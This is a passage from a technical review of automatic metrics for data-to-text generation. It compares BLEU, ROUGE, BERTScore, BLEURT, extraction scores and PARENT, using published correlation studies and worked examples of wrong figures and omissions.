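The wrong figure now matches a reference, as do the words after it, and BLEU rises to 0.91. Omissions can also go unpenalized, because if one of several references leaves a value out, a system can follow that reference without lowering its score.

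Word overlap also rewards common phrases. Caglayan and colleagues searched a set of training captions for the sentence that would score best if a system gave it for every video in the test set. The best was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for a leading model that used the videos. Each video had up to 41 reference captions, which probably raised the score of such a general sentence.

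For long summaries, nobody could write enough references, and Thomson and colleagues consider a small set inadequate for basketball games.

Dhingra and colleagues tried another remedy, a version of BLEU called BLEU-T that treats the values in the table as extra references. A summary then gets credit for "Seattle, Washington" even though the reference doesn't contain the words in that form. This partly fixes the problem of divergent references, and BLEU-T agreed with human preferences on WikiBio better than BLEU did.

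But BLEU-T gives credit for a value anywhere in the sentence. The table lists Skokie, Illinois, as Dahlquist's place of death, so "born in Skokie, Illinois" would get credit for the town and the state. The year's correct revenue total, 195 million, would get no credit because no cell contains it. "Silkworm" would still count as a match because the original reference is still used. The same researchers' PARENT score goes further and weights n-grams by how well the table supports them.

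### Learned similarity scores

Neural networks can also compare the meanings of words instead of their spelling. BERTScore, from Zhang and colleagues, uses BERT or a similar pretrained network to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. Here x is the reference, with m tokens, and y is the generated text, with n tokens:

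recall = (1/m) × the sum, over every token in x, of its highest similarity to any token in y

precision = (1/n) × the sum, over every token in y, of its highest similarity to any token in x

BERTScore is usually reported as the F1 of its precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues designed it partly to handle paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can score "imported" and "foreign" as similar in this context.

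BERTScore fixes much of this problem. Sai and colleagues found that its scores, like those of their human judges, did not drop for a different correct reference, and that it coped well when they wrote a number as a word. Function words also do not dominate BERTScore. In the caption experiment, replacing "a" lowered BERTScore by 13% and BLEU by 54%, and replacing the same number of random content words lowered BERTScore more than replacing "a" did.

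However, BERTScore can give credit for wrong values for the same reason it gives credit for synonyms. The numbers 70 and 90 are both round amounts of money in the same position, so their vectors are likely to be similar. If the similarity were 0.9, replacing one with the other in the 20-token revenue sentence would lower the score by only about 0.005. An optional setting gives more weight to tokens that occur in few references, which would make "70" count for more than "the" but wouldn't make 70 and 90 less similar.

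*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for word changes that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. The successful changes often involved articles, pronouns and numbers, including dates and times, and in some examples the score rose slightly. Because the search was designed to find failures, it doesn't show how often they occur. When the researchers turned the patterns into general rules, such as switching pronouns, BERTScore failed to penalize the changes in only some of the texts.

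BLEURT learns from examples what score to give. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes two stages of training after the basic BERT model. The network first learns from artificial sentence pairs, with automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE as the targets, and then from human ratings of system outputs. According to *BLEURT* (2020), the artificial pairs come from about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia passages. The researchers altered the passages by having BERT fill in gaps, translating the text into another language and back, or deleting random words. The deletions were meant to prepare the network for omissions.

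If the gap-filling in this training replaces one year with another, BLEU hardly changes, so the network learns that the two sentences are nearly equivalent. The human ratings could correct this, but they come from machine translation, where few sentences contain as many figures as a table summary.

Sai and colleagues tested BERTScore and BLEURT on translations in which they changed names and numbers, added "not", or replaced words with their opposites. People considered these changes serious, but both scores fell much less than the human ratings did. BLEURT also did worse than BERTScore when they wrote a number as a word, which does not affect accuracy.

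Even a learned score that could distinguish 70 from 90 perfectly would still compare the summary only with a reference. It would penalize a summary for including a correct second-quarter figure that the analyst had left out, or for omitting Dahlquist's band. Thomson and colleagues think that BERTScore and BLEURT may be useful for shorter texts, but advise against using them on basketball summaries unless someone first shows that they work there.

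## How well BLEU and ROUGE agree with human judgements

Researchers test BLEU and ROUGE by collecting human judgements of many generated texts and checking whether the texts or systems that people prefer also score higher. The scores agree with human judgements best when all the texts have to express the same content. They agree much less on single texts, and on some datasets the system with the best score is also the least accurate.

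### How researchers test a metric

People either rate each text on a scale, for example from 1 to 6 for accuracy, or see two texts about the same data and choose the better one. Researchers then usually calculate the correlation between the human scores and the metric's. If x stands for the metric's scores, y for the human ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, Pearson's correlation is:

r = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(sum of (x − x̄)² × sum of (y − ȳ)²)

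Pearson's correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

A system-level correlation uses one pair of numbers for each system: its metric score and its average human rating over the whole test set. An instance-level correlation uses one pair for each text. In this invented example, three systems describe the same three tables, and each cell gives a text's BLEU score (out of 100) followed by its human rating. For simplicity, a system's BLEU score is the average over its texts.

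| System | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 4 | 30, 3 | 40, 2 | 30, 3 |
| B | 30, 5 | 40, 4 | 50, 3 | 40, 4 |
| C | 40, 6 | 50, 5 | 60, 4 | 50, 5 |

The system-level correlation is 1. Over all nine texts it is 0, and within each system it is −1, because the text with the highest BLEU is the one people liked least. A developer could safely use these scores to choose system C, but not to find system C's weakest text.

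Real results are rarely this extreme, but averaging has a similar effect on them. Whether one text shares its reference's wording is partly luck, which tends to average out over hundreds of texts. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human judgements is above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single segments.

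System-level correlations are also limited because most studies compare only a few systems. Pearson's correlation has to exceed 0.95 with four systems, or 0.67 with nine, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that most papers either had no human evaluation or didn't compare it with their automatic scores.

### Early tests on forecasts, restaurants and hotels

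In *Validity of Some Metrics for NLG Evaluation*, Reiter and Belz (2009) tested evaluation metrics on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In the second of two experiments, 14 experienced forecast readers saw the weather data and rated texts written by six systems and by human forecasters. They rated accuracy and clarity on seven-point scales. Three meteorologists wrote separate reference texts from the data.

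| Source of the text | Who chose the content | Accuracy | Clarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime (handwritten rules) | The system | 5.07 | 5.04 | 0.19 |
| Template | The system | 4.46 | 4.04 | 0.11 |
| Statistical system, likeliest wording | Forecasters | 4.32 | 4.79 | 0.24 |
| Human forecasters | Forecasters | 4.11 | 4.50 | 0.23 |
| SumTime wording rules only | Forecasters | 3.96 | 4.61 | 0.28 |
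| Statistical system, varied wording | Forecasters | 3.89 | 4.54 | 0.22 |
| Statistical system, random wording | Forecasters | 3.79 | 3.64 | 0.16 |

BLEU had a correlation of 0.58 with clarity ratings and −0.28 with accuracy ratings. For ROUGE-2, the correlations were 0.40 and −0.38. The two systems with the best accuracy ratings came fifth and last on BLEU. SumTime appears in the table twice, with the same wording rules but different ways of choosing content. When it used the forecasters' choice of content instead of its own, its accuracy rating was more than a point lower, but its BLEU score was higher.

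BLEU's correlation rose to 0.86 for clarity and 0.50 for accuracy when the two systems that chose their own content were left out. Overlap scores therefore seem to work better when the content is fixed, though this comparison has only five data points. Reiter and Belz acknowledge that none of their correlations would pass a strict significance test. BLEU ranked the better system higher in all three pairs of systems whose clarity ratings clearly differed, but in only one of the four pairs whose accuracy ratings clearly differed.

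Automatic scores agree even less with human ratings of single texts. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) had three crowdworkers rate each of 2,460 restaurant and hotel descriptions from three systems for informativeness, naturalness and quality. They compared the ratings with 21 automatic scores, separately for each system and dataset. The best word-based score for informativeness had a correlation of between 0.09 and 0.30, while random numbers reached 0.09. The highest positive correlation for any score was 0.33, for the number of words per sentence.

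In one example, the reference was "the donatello has internet", and a system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". The system's sentence received the top human rating of 6, but all its overlap scores were below 1.5 on the same scale.

The correlations were weak partly because most of the texts were good. Workers gave 79% of them high marks for informativeness, which left few differences to detect. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 among the texts with low marks, but barely reached 0.2 among the rest. Overlap scores may therefore help developers find the worst failures, even though they can't separate adequate texts from good ones.

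Novikova and colleagues nevertheless consider the metrics reliable for whole systems. They compared two systems on each of three datasets, and each time the system with more overlap also had the higher informativeness rating. This evidence is thin, because agreement on all three datasets would happen by chance one time in eight.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, taken from 34 papers. Its thresholds come from medicine, where researchers test whether a laboratory measurement can substitute for patient survival as an outcome. A correlation of at least 0.85 is high, and one from 0.70 to 0.85 is medium. Correlations were mostly medium or high only for whole machine translation systems. For systems that generate text from data or other non-linguistic input, correlations were poor both for whole systems and for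 single texts.

The results also varied widely between similar tests. In an annual competition on translating German news into English, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. A high correlation on one set of systems is therefore weak evidence that BLEU will agree with human judgements on another. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

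### The WikiBio experiment

Dhingra and colleagues tested overlap scores on WikiBio, where most references contain information that the table lacks. They built 16 systems: one based on templates, two simple neural networks, and 13 versions of a stronger network that can copy words from the table. The 13 versions differed in how they searched for the best sentence and handled sentence length, and four also reranked their candidates using a fact extractor. All 13 produced fluent text, so their outputs differed mainly in how much information they contained and how accurate it was.

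Crowdworkers saw a table with two texts and chose the better summary. The researchers asked them to consider naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, and to count unsupported information against a text even if it was true. About 500 workers made 8,800 judgements, eight for each of 1,100 tables. The researchers then calculated each system's score from how often workers preferred it to the alternatives.

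The copying network scored 0.40 and the human-written references 0.20. On this dataset, people often preferred the network's version to the reference, although BLEU and ROUGE treat the reference as the ideal text.

Dhingra and colleagues calculated the system-level correlations separately for four very different systems (the template system, the two simple networks and one copying network) and for the 13 versions of the copying network. METEOR is an overlap score that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and BLEU-T also counts values from the table.

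| Metric | Four different systems | 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BLEU-T | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The right-hand column matters more to a developer choosing between versions of the same system. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have tended to pick the versions that people liked less. BLEU was a better guide, but still a weak one. The best untuned version of PARENT, the researchers' own score, reached 0.91 in the left-hand column and 0.76 in the right-hand one.

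The 0.55 for BLEU is less certain than its margin of about 0.07 implies. The researchers estimated that margin by repeatedly resampling the tables, but they used the same four systems each time. Four other systems could have given a very different figure.

They also varied the proportion of references that the table fully supported. BLEU's correlation with human judgements changed considerably. For the 13 similar versions, it was lowest when the table fully supported every reference, because such references tend to omit much of the table.

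For single pairs of texts, BLEU agreed with the worker's choice 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best metric agreed only about 61% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the workers, since only one person judged each pair.

### High scores for less accurate systems

Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, also used WikiBio. They trained a network to distinguish supported from unsupported words in its training texts, and compared it with several other systems. A program estimated the share of hallucinated words in each system's output. For three of the systems, human annotators also judged the texts for 300 tables.

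| System | BLEU | Words labelled as hallucinated | Texts judged fully factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical network | 45.1 | 10.1% | 55.0% |
| Standard network | 41.8 | 4.2% | – |
| Rebuffel and colleagues' network | 41.6 | 1.4% | 76.6% |
| Network with learned templates | 35.2 | 8.0% | – |
| Standard network, trained on filtered texts | 34.7 | 0.7% | 86.1% |

The system with the highest BLEU also had the highest hallucination rate, about seven times that of the researchers' own network. The comparison isn't neutral, because the program that measured hallucinations had also labelled the words used to train that network. When checked against human labels, the program found only about 60% of the hallucinated words. But for the three systems that people judged, the order by factual accuracy was also the reverse of the order by BLEU.

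The most likely explanation is that the references contain a lot of unsupported content. The program labelled 23.8% of their words as hallucinated, so a network that imitates them closely gets a higher BLEU score but also adds unsupported details. For example, the hierarchical network connected the historian Wayne R. Dynes with the University of Texas at Austin, although the table named no university.

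A lower BLEU score did not always accompany higher accuracy, though, since the network with learned templates had both a low BLEU score and a high hallucination rate. Filtering the training texts also reduced coverage. The resulting summaries covered an average of 4.07 table cells, compared with about 4.45 for the other two systems that people judged.

Rebuffel and colleagues found a similar inversion when they trained four networks on ToTTo's uncorrected Wikipedia sentences. The standard network had the highest BLEU (21.3) but the lowest share of texts that annotators judged fully factual (20.6%). The researchers' own network had a BLEU of 18.4, and 55.9% of its texts were judged fully factual.

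A system can also score high on BLEU while omitting entities from its input. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, examined 25 systems from the WebNLG competitions of 2017 and 2020. Their program flagged texts in which it did not find every person, place, date or other entity from the input. Of the eight 2020 systems with the highest BLEU, only three were also among the eight with the lowest share of flagged texts. The other five had 10% to 22% of their texts flagged. RALI, a rule-based system, ranked eleventh on BLEU but had the lowest share of flagged texts, at 3%.

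When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that every omission the program had flagged for RALI was a false alarm, as were 49% of those for bt5, which came fifth on BLEU. Correcting for this would lower RALI's omission rate to about zero and bt5's from 20% to perhaps 10%, so bt5's rate would still be higher.

One text in the study had a BLEU of 47.9, within the range of the leading systems' overall scores. It said that the Acharya Institute of Technology was in Mumbai, but according to the data, it is in Bangalore. The council that granted the institute technical campus status is in Mumbai, which the text didn't mention.

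### Better agreement on WebNLG

WebNLG also provides the best evidence in BLEU's favour. Dhingra and colleagues used the human ratings from the 2017 competition, in which nine systems described the same 223 inputs. BLEU's system-level correlation was 0.78 with ratings of meaning, 0.81 with fluency and 0.86 with grammar. The published figures for ROUGE match METEOR's in every column, including 0.58 for meaning. This is probably a misprint, so ROUGE's true result is uncertain.

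The task suits overlap scores much better than WikiBio does. The texts are short, with one to five facts each, and every fact is required, so a system can't lose points for choosing different but equally good facts. Each input has up to three references, which match the data closely, so a system that omits a fact usually also omits words that every reference contains. Similarly, BLEU agreed better with readers' judgements of the wind forecasts when all the texts had the same content.

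The nine systems also differed widely in quality. Faille and colleagues report that the share of texts with a missing entity ranged from 10% to 77%. Any reasonable score can separate systems that far apart, and a few very poor systems can produce a high correlation even if the score ranks the better ones in the wrong order.

Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, analysed ratings of the same nine systems and reached a less favourable conclusion. She used Spearman's correlation and a stricter significance test, and found only one significant system-level correlation, between METEOR and ratings of meaning. For single texts, all correlations between metrics and ratings were significant, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73. The difference in significance is largely due to sample size, as there were about 2,000 texts but only nine systems.

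BLEU's correlation with ratings of meaning for single WebNLG texts is 0.59, about twice the best figure for informativeness in the restaurant and hotel study. It may be lower for newer systems. Faille and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations for texts with at least one apparently missing entity. BLEU's correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.53 in 2017, and in 2020 its correlations were 0.42 with correctness and 0.30 with coverage of the data. The decline would fit the pattern of weaker agreement for better systems, but the competition had also changed its rating questions.

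### What the human ratings measured

A metric's correlation with human judgements is weak evidence that it detects hallucinations if people were judging something else. The informativeness question in the restaurant and hotel study asked whether a text gave all the useful information in the data, so a text that did this but also mentioned a car park that wasn't in the data could still receive full marks. The WikiBio workers had to consider unsupported content, but they made a single choice that also covered naturalness and informativeness, so a metric could agree with many of their choices by rewarding fluent sentences.

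A reader's judgement of one quality can influence their judgement of another, even when they rate the two separately. In the forecast study, ratings of accuracy and clarity correlated at 0.58. Reiter and Belz could not tell whether readers had confused the two or whether the more accurate systems also wrote more clearly. For the 2020 WebNLG texts that appeared to omit an entity, the correlation between correctness and fluency was 0.71, much higher than the 0.42 between correctness and BLEU.

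Dušek and Kasner found that WebNLG's annotators tended to mark down accurate texts that were ungrammatical or badly organised. They reviewed 100 cases in which the human rating disagreed with their own automatic checker, and concluded that the rating was wrong in 42. Faille and colleagues looked at 41 texts from 2017 that had the lowest rating for meaning but mentioned over 90% of the input's entities. Most contained errors, but four were entirely correct. Such rating errors lower the correlation that even a perfect accuracy metric could achieve. The influence of grammar on the ratings probably raises their correlation with BLEU, which agrees best with grammar ratings.

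Raters in the 2020 competition scored several aspects of meaning separately. *XQDT* (2026) multiplies the correctness and relevance ratings to get a human measure of precision, and uses the coverage rating as a measure of recall. Researchers can then test separately how well a metric detects unsupported statements and how well it detects omissions.

Overall preference may also depend on who is judging, since people who rely on a text may care more about accuracy than crowdworkers who only compare sentences. In an earlier evaluation of SumTime, when forecast readers found one text more accurate and another easier to read, they considered the more accurate one more appropriate 55% of the time and the more readable one 18% of the time.

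### Tests on the output of language models

Recent tests on language models have produced conflicting results, and the two described here did not involve tables. *BALSAM* (2025), a collection of tests for Arabic language models, found very poor correlations between human judgements and both BLEU and ROUGE, although the results varied widely between types of task. Arabic words take many forms, which makes exact matches less likely. The models' style also seems to have lowered the correlations, which generally improved when another model first extracted the answer from the surrounding text.

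*BenGER* (2026) reports much better agreement on solutions to German legal problems. Reviewers graded 45 solutions without knowing who had written them, and their grades had a correlation of 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE. The correlations were the same for the 15 solutions written by language models, but with so few texts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 is about 0.3 to 0.9. A good legal solution has to cover particular issues in standard terms, so overlap with a reference answer may reflect its content better than it would for an open-ended summary.

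As models improve, correlation becomes a less useful test. Song and colleagues found this when they compared people's error counts with those of a language model, using 48 texts from four systems for each kind of data. For encyclopedia facts, errors were so rare that the system-level correlation was unstable. If every text has zero errors, the denominator of Pearson's formula is zero and the correlation is undefined.

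## Scores that compare the summary with the table

Extraction scores extract records from a summary and look them up in the table, while a score called PARENT checks how many of the summary's words and phrases the table supports. Both have agreed with human preferences better than BLEU does, but both miss many wrong values.

### Turning the text back into records

Wiseman and colleagues based their extraction scores on the idea that it is much easier to extract facts from a text than to write an accurate one. Their program splits a basketball summary into sentences and marks every player, team and city in the database. It also marks every number, including those written as words, except misleading ones such as the "three" in "three-point". It then pairs each name with each number in the same sentence. A neural classifier reads the sentence and assigns each pair one of 39 types, such as points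 or rebounds, or the label "none" if the two are unrelated. The program can look up each typed pair, called a record, in the table.

Nobody had to label training examples by hand. If a name and a number in a human-written sentence matched a record, the program gave the pair that record's type, and it labelled all other pairs "none". Some pairs match several records, for example when a player has five rebounds and five assists. The training therefore accepts any type that fits:

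loss for a pair = −log(sum of the probabilities of all types that fit)

In the analyst's revenue sentence with 90 in place of 70, the names are the third and fourth quarters and the numbers are 30 and 90, which makes four pairs. A good classifier would label (third quarter, 30) and (fourth quarter, 90) as revenue and the other two pairs as "none".

Three scores use the extracted records. Relation generation compares them with the table:

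relation generation precision = extracted records that are in the table / all extracted records

Researchers usually also report how many correct records the program found. Content selection compares the records with those extracted from the reference text:

content selection precision = records extracted from both texts / records extracted from the generated text

content selection recall = records extracted from both texts / records extracted from the reference

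Content ordering compares the order of the two lists. It counts the insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one list into the other, scales the count by length and subtracts it from 1.

In the example, the table contains the third-quarter record but not the one with 90, so relation generation precision is 1/2. The reference yields 30 for the third quarter and 70 for the fourth, so content selection precision and recall are also 1/2. With a perfect extractor, other versions of the sentence would score as follows:

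| Change to the analyst's sentence | Still correct? | BLEU | Relation generation precision | Content selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sharply" becomes "steeply" | Yes | 0.86 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Whole sentence becomes the paraphrase | Yes | 0 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| "70" becomes "90" | No | 0.86 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "30" and "70" change places | No | 0.91 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| "rose" becomes "fell" | No | 0.86 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
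| Third quarter left out | Yes | 0.33 | 1/1 | 1/2 |

Extraction handles synonyms, paraphrases and swapped figures far better than BLEU does, and it shows developers which record failed. But "rose" and "fell" aren't part of any record, so a summary that reverses the direction of a change gets the same score. Relation generation precision also doesn't penalize omissions. Content selection recall does, but only when the reference contains the omitted record.

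### The template and the neural networks

Wiseman and colleagues used these scores to compare their template system with neural networks on RotoWire. The table shows results on the development set, the games they used while building the systems.

| Source of the text | BLEU | Relation generation precision | Correct records per text | Content selection precision | Content selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
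| Template | 6.9 | 99% | 50 | 18% | 66% |
| Best neural network | 14.5 | 71% | 13 | 22% | 27% |
| Least accurate neural network | 10.2 | 47% | 11 | 17% | 26% |
| Human writers | 100 | 92% | 13 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the best neural network, even though nearly three in ten of the facts extracted from its summaries were wrong. The template system had less than half its BLEU score but almost no wrong facts, and it included more than twice as many of the records mentioned in the human-written summary.

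The template's selection precision is low mostly because it reports so many facts. The extractor found about 14 records, right or wrong, in a human summary and 50 in a template text. Even if the template text included all 14, its precision would be only 28%. Whether the other 36 records are a fault depends on the reader, since a fantasy basketball player may well want a full line of statistics.

The human writers' 92% reflects the extractor's mistakes as well as the writers' own errors, but the score can't separate the two.

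Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) found in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* that a bug in the original scoring code caused it to ignore numbers written as words. Fixing the bug raised the 2017 network's count from about 17 correct records per text to 24, although the texts had not changed. With the corrected code, precision was 99.9% for the template, 75% for the 2017 network and 87% for their own content-planning network.

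They also gave their network the ordered list of records extracted from each human summary. Its texts then closely matched the references in content, with a selection precision of 89% and a recall of 86%. But BLEU rose only to 24, so on these summaries it mostly measured wording.

### Agreement with human fact counts

Puduppully and colleagues had crowdworkers check sentences about 30 games against the statistics and count the supported and contradicted facts. The last column of this table gives the share of facts that were supported, calculated from those counts.

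| Source of the text | Relation generation precision | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.9% | 6.98 | 0.21 | 97% |
| Content-planning network | 87% | 4.90 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 2017 network | 75% | 3.19 | 1.09 | 75% |

The precision scores are very close to the workers' shares. With only three systems, the match could be partly luck, but Wiseman and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier count. Of their four networks, the least precise had the lowest share of supported facts, and the two most precise had the highest.

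However, the content-planning network's summaries contradicted the table almost as often per sentence as the 2017 network's did. Their precision was higher mainly because they contained more correct facts. A summary dense with facts can therefore have high precision and still contain many errors.

The content ordering score has less support from human ratings. Wiseman and colleagues had workers rate the order of facts in 30 summaries on a seven-point scale and found no significant difference between any two sources of summaries, including the human writers.

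### How many errors the extractor finds

The workers in these studies counted facts but did not list errors, so their counts can't show whether the extractor flagged the right facts. Thomson and Reiter checked this using their annotators' list of 418 errors in 21 basketball summaries. They used an extended extractor that also covered the day of the game and each team's next opponent, trained it with several settings, and kept the six best models.

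| Type of error | Errors on the list | Share found | Share of reports that were on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 34% | 57% |
| Name | 105 | 39% | 76% |
| All other types | 129 | 0% | – |

The extractor found about a quarter of the errors. It can't report a wrong word, a misleading context or an uncheckable claim, because its records contain only names and numbers. More than four in ten of the number errors it reported were not on the human annotators' list. The comparison was somewhat generous to the extractor, because Thomson and Reiter counted a match when annotators had marked one wrong name and the extractor had instead reported several wrong numbers.

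The misses often involved facts that the table doesn't list in the same form. For example, one generated text said that the Toronto Raptors had outscored Miami 64–52 in the first half. The table gives points for each quarter but not for each half, so the claim had no record to compare against. The extractor also had trouble with "double-double" and with a player's total over two games.

The extractor's training adds to the problem because, according to Thomson and colleagues, it includes only facts that were in the data and no examples of hallucinations. If the extractor labels an invented claim "none", the claim drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of precision, so the score stays the same.

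This explains how two systems with a precision above 87% could still average 17 and 19 errors per text. For the content-planning network, the extractor found about 39 records per text, of which 34 matched the table and five did not. Annotators later found an average of 13 wrong names and numbers in that network's texts, plus almost six errors of other types. Even if all five mismatches were real errors, they would account for less than 40% of the wrong names and numbers. The two counts came from different games, and the extractor counts repeated facts only once, but neither difference is likely to explain so large a gap.

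### Extraction scores for language models

Researchers still use these scores. In *Tree-of-Text*, Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write sports reports. Their own method has the model split large tables into smaller ones, describe each and merge the descriptions. On an enlarged version of RotoWire, relation generation precision ranged only from 93.5% to 95.1%.

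Human annotators found much larger differences in a sample of ten games. They counted 2.11 contradicted facts per summary for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons before it writes, and 0.44 for Tree-of-Text. Chain-of-thought had the lowest precision and Tree-of-Text the highest, so the score ranked them correctly, but it showed only a very small gap where the annotators found a nearly fivefold difference. On baseball games the score ranked the two methods in the wrong order, giving chain-of-thought higher precision (88.6% against 87.0%) even though it had more contradictions (1.67 against 0.89).

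For badminton, the researchers had reports on only 58 matches, too few to train an extractor, so they prompted a language model to extract the records. The model found 77% of the facts in a set annotated by hand, and 94% of the records it extracted were in the annotations. Prompting makes it easy to use extraction scores on a new subject. But the prompt included every record from the match's tables, which may encourage the model to report facts that agree with the tables and overlook those that don't.

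### How PARENT works

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for datasets such as WikiBio, whose references often don't match their tables. PARENT compares n-grams, as BLEU does, but weights them by how well the table supports them.

The weight w(g) is an estimate of the probability that an n-gram g is correct given the table, which the researchers call its entailment probability. In the simpler version of PARENT, it is just word overlap:

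w(g) = tokens of g that occur in the table / all tokens of g

The table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist contains "Seattle" but not "band", so "Seattle band" has a weight of 1/2. The other version learns from training pairs the probability that a word appears in a text when a given word is in the table. It can learn, for instance, that "drummer" often goes with "drums". For each token it takes the highest of these probabilities across the words in the table, and w(g) is the geometric mean of those values over the tokens in g.

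An n-gram in the generated text gets full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise gets w(g). If p(g) is 1 for an n-gram that matches the reference and 0 for one that doesn't, with clipping as in BLEU, then for each length n:

entailed precision = sum of [p(g) + (1 − p(g)) × w(g)] / number of n-grams in the generated text

PARENT combines the precisions for lengths 1 to 4 with a geometric mean. Its recall has two parts. The part based on the reference gives little weight to phrases that the table doesn't support, so a system loses little by leaving them out:

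recall against the reference = sum of w(g) over reference n-grams that the text contains / sum of w(g) over all reference n-grams

This also uses the geometric mean over the four lengths. The other part measures how much of the table the text covers. For a table with K records, it uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) from ROUGE-L:

recall against the table = (1/K) × sum over the records of LCS(value, text) / number of tokens in the value

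A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two:

recall = (recall against the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against the table)^λ

PARENT is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over all the texts. Because recall is a product, a system can't score well by copying values from the table without forming sentences.

Researchers can tune λ to human ratings when they have them. Otherwise they set 1 − λ to the share of the table that the reference covers. If the reference covers the whole table, λ is 0 and only the reference counts. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6, so the table counts more than the reference. In WebNLG, the references often cover all the data, so λ is 0.

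Dhingra and colleagues report PARENT scores of 0.76 for the Dahlquist text with the invented band (Grateful Dead), 0.82 for the one that says only that he was a drummer, and 0.84 for the one that adds his birthplace. A careful reader would rank the texts the same way, but BLEU scored the text with the invented band highest.

"Grateful Dead" is in neither the reference nor the table, so it lowers precision. The short text loses little for not mentioning the band Silkworm, because the table doesn't support that name. "Seattle, Washington" gets credit twice, because the table supports it and it increases the text's coverage of the table. The differences are small, though, and the text with the invented band scores only 0.06 lower than the one that mentions no band.

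### PARENT's agreement with people

In the WikiBio experiment described earlier, Dhingra and colleagues also tested extraction scores. The original extractor only works when every table has the same attributes, which WikiBio tables don't, so they trained a network to rewrite a biography as a table. The network did this badly, with an F1 of only 0.35 against the real tables. The accompanying table gives system-level correlations with human preferences.

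| Score | Four different systems | 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Content selection (F1) | 0.74 | −0.60 |
| Relation generation precision | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Relation generation F1 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, learned weights | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, word overlap | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, word overlap, tuned λ | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The scores that use the table are much better than BLEU at comparing similar systems. Content selection extracts facts in the same way as relation generation but compares them with the reference, and its correlation is strongly negative. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from comparing the facts with the table. The extractor was poor but apparently good enough for averages over many texts. However, four of the 13 versions had used the same extractor to choose among candidate sentences, so the test of relation generation was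 not fully independent.

PARENT's lead over relation generation F1 is clear only for the four different systems, which is a very small sample. The tuned figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose λ to fit the same judgements they used for the test.

The average of PARENT's two correlations is 0.84. It drops to 0.33 without recall against the table, and to 0.17 without the weights w(g).

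PARENT also did well on WebNLG, where the references match the data. With learned weights, it had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings of meaning, compared with 0.78 for BLEU. CIDEr reached 0.86 without using the table, so using the table adds little when the references are good.

PARENT is only slightly better than BLEU for scoring single texts. It matched a worker's choice between two texts 59.8% of the time with word overlap and 60.6% with learned weights, compared with 58.8% for relation generation F1 and 55.6% for BLEU. A developer can use PARENT to compare systems, but not to decide which summaries to correct.

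### Wrong quarters, totals and paraphrases

PARENT checks whether a word is in the table, but not whether it is in the right row. The effect can be calculated for the revenue table using the word-overlap version, with the analyst's sentence as the reference and the four revenue figures as the values to cover. The analyst gives two of the four figures, so λ is 0.5.

| Generated sentence | Correct? | BLEU | PARENT |
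|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with the second-quarter figure added | Yes | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Exact copy of the reference | Yes | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "sharply" becomes "steeply" | Yes | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| "rose" becomes "fell" | No | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| "30" and "70" change places | No | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| "70" becomes "55" | No | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| "70" becomes "90" | No | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0 | 0.18 |

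PARENT improves on BLEU in two of these cases. It rewards the sentence that adds a correct figure, and it strongly penalizes 90, which isn't in the table. But 55 is in the table as the second quarter's revenue, so PARENT penalizes a summary much less for giving it as the fourth quarter's. Swapping the two figures makes both statements wrong but lowers the score no more than replacing "sharply" with a synonym. Relation generation would catch both errors, as long as the extractor linked each figure to the right quarter.

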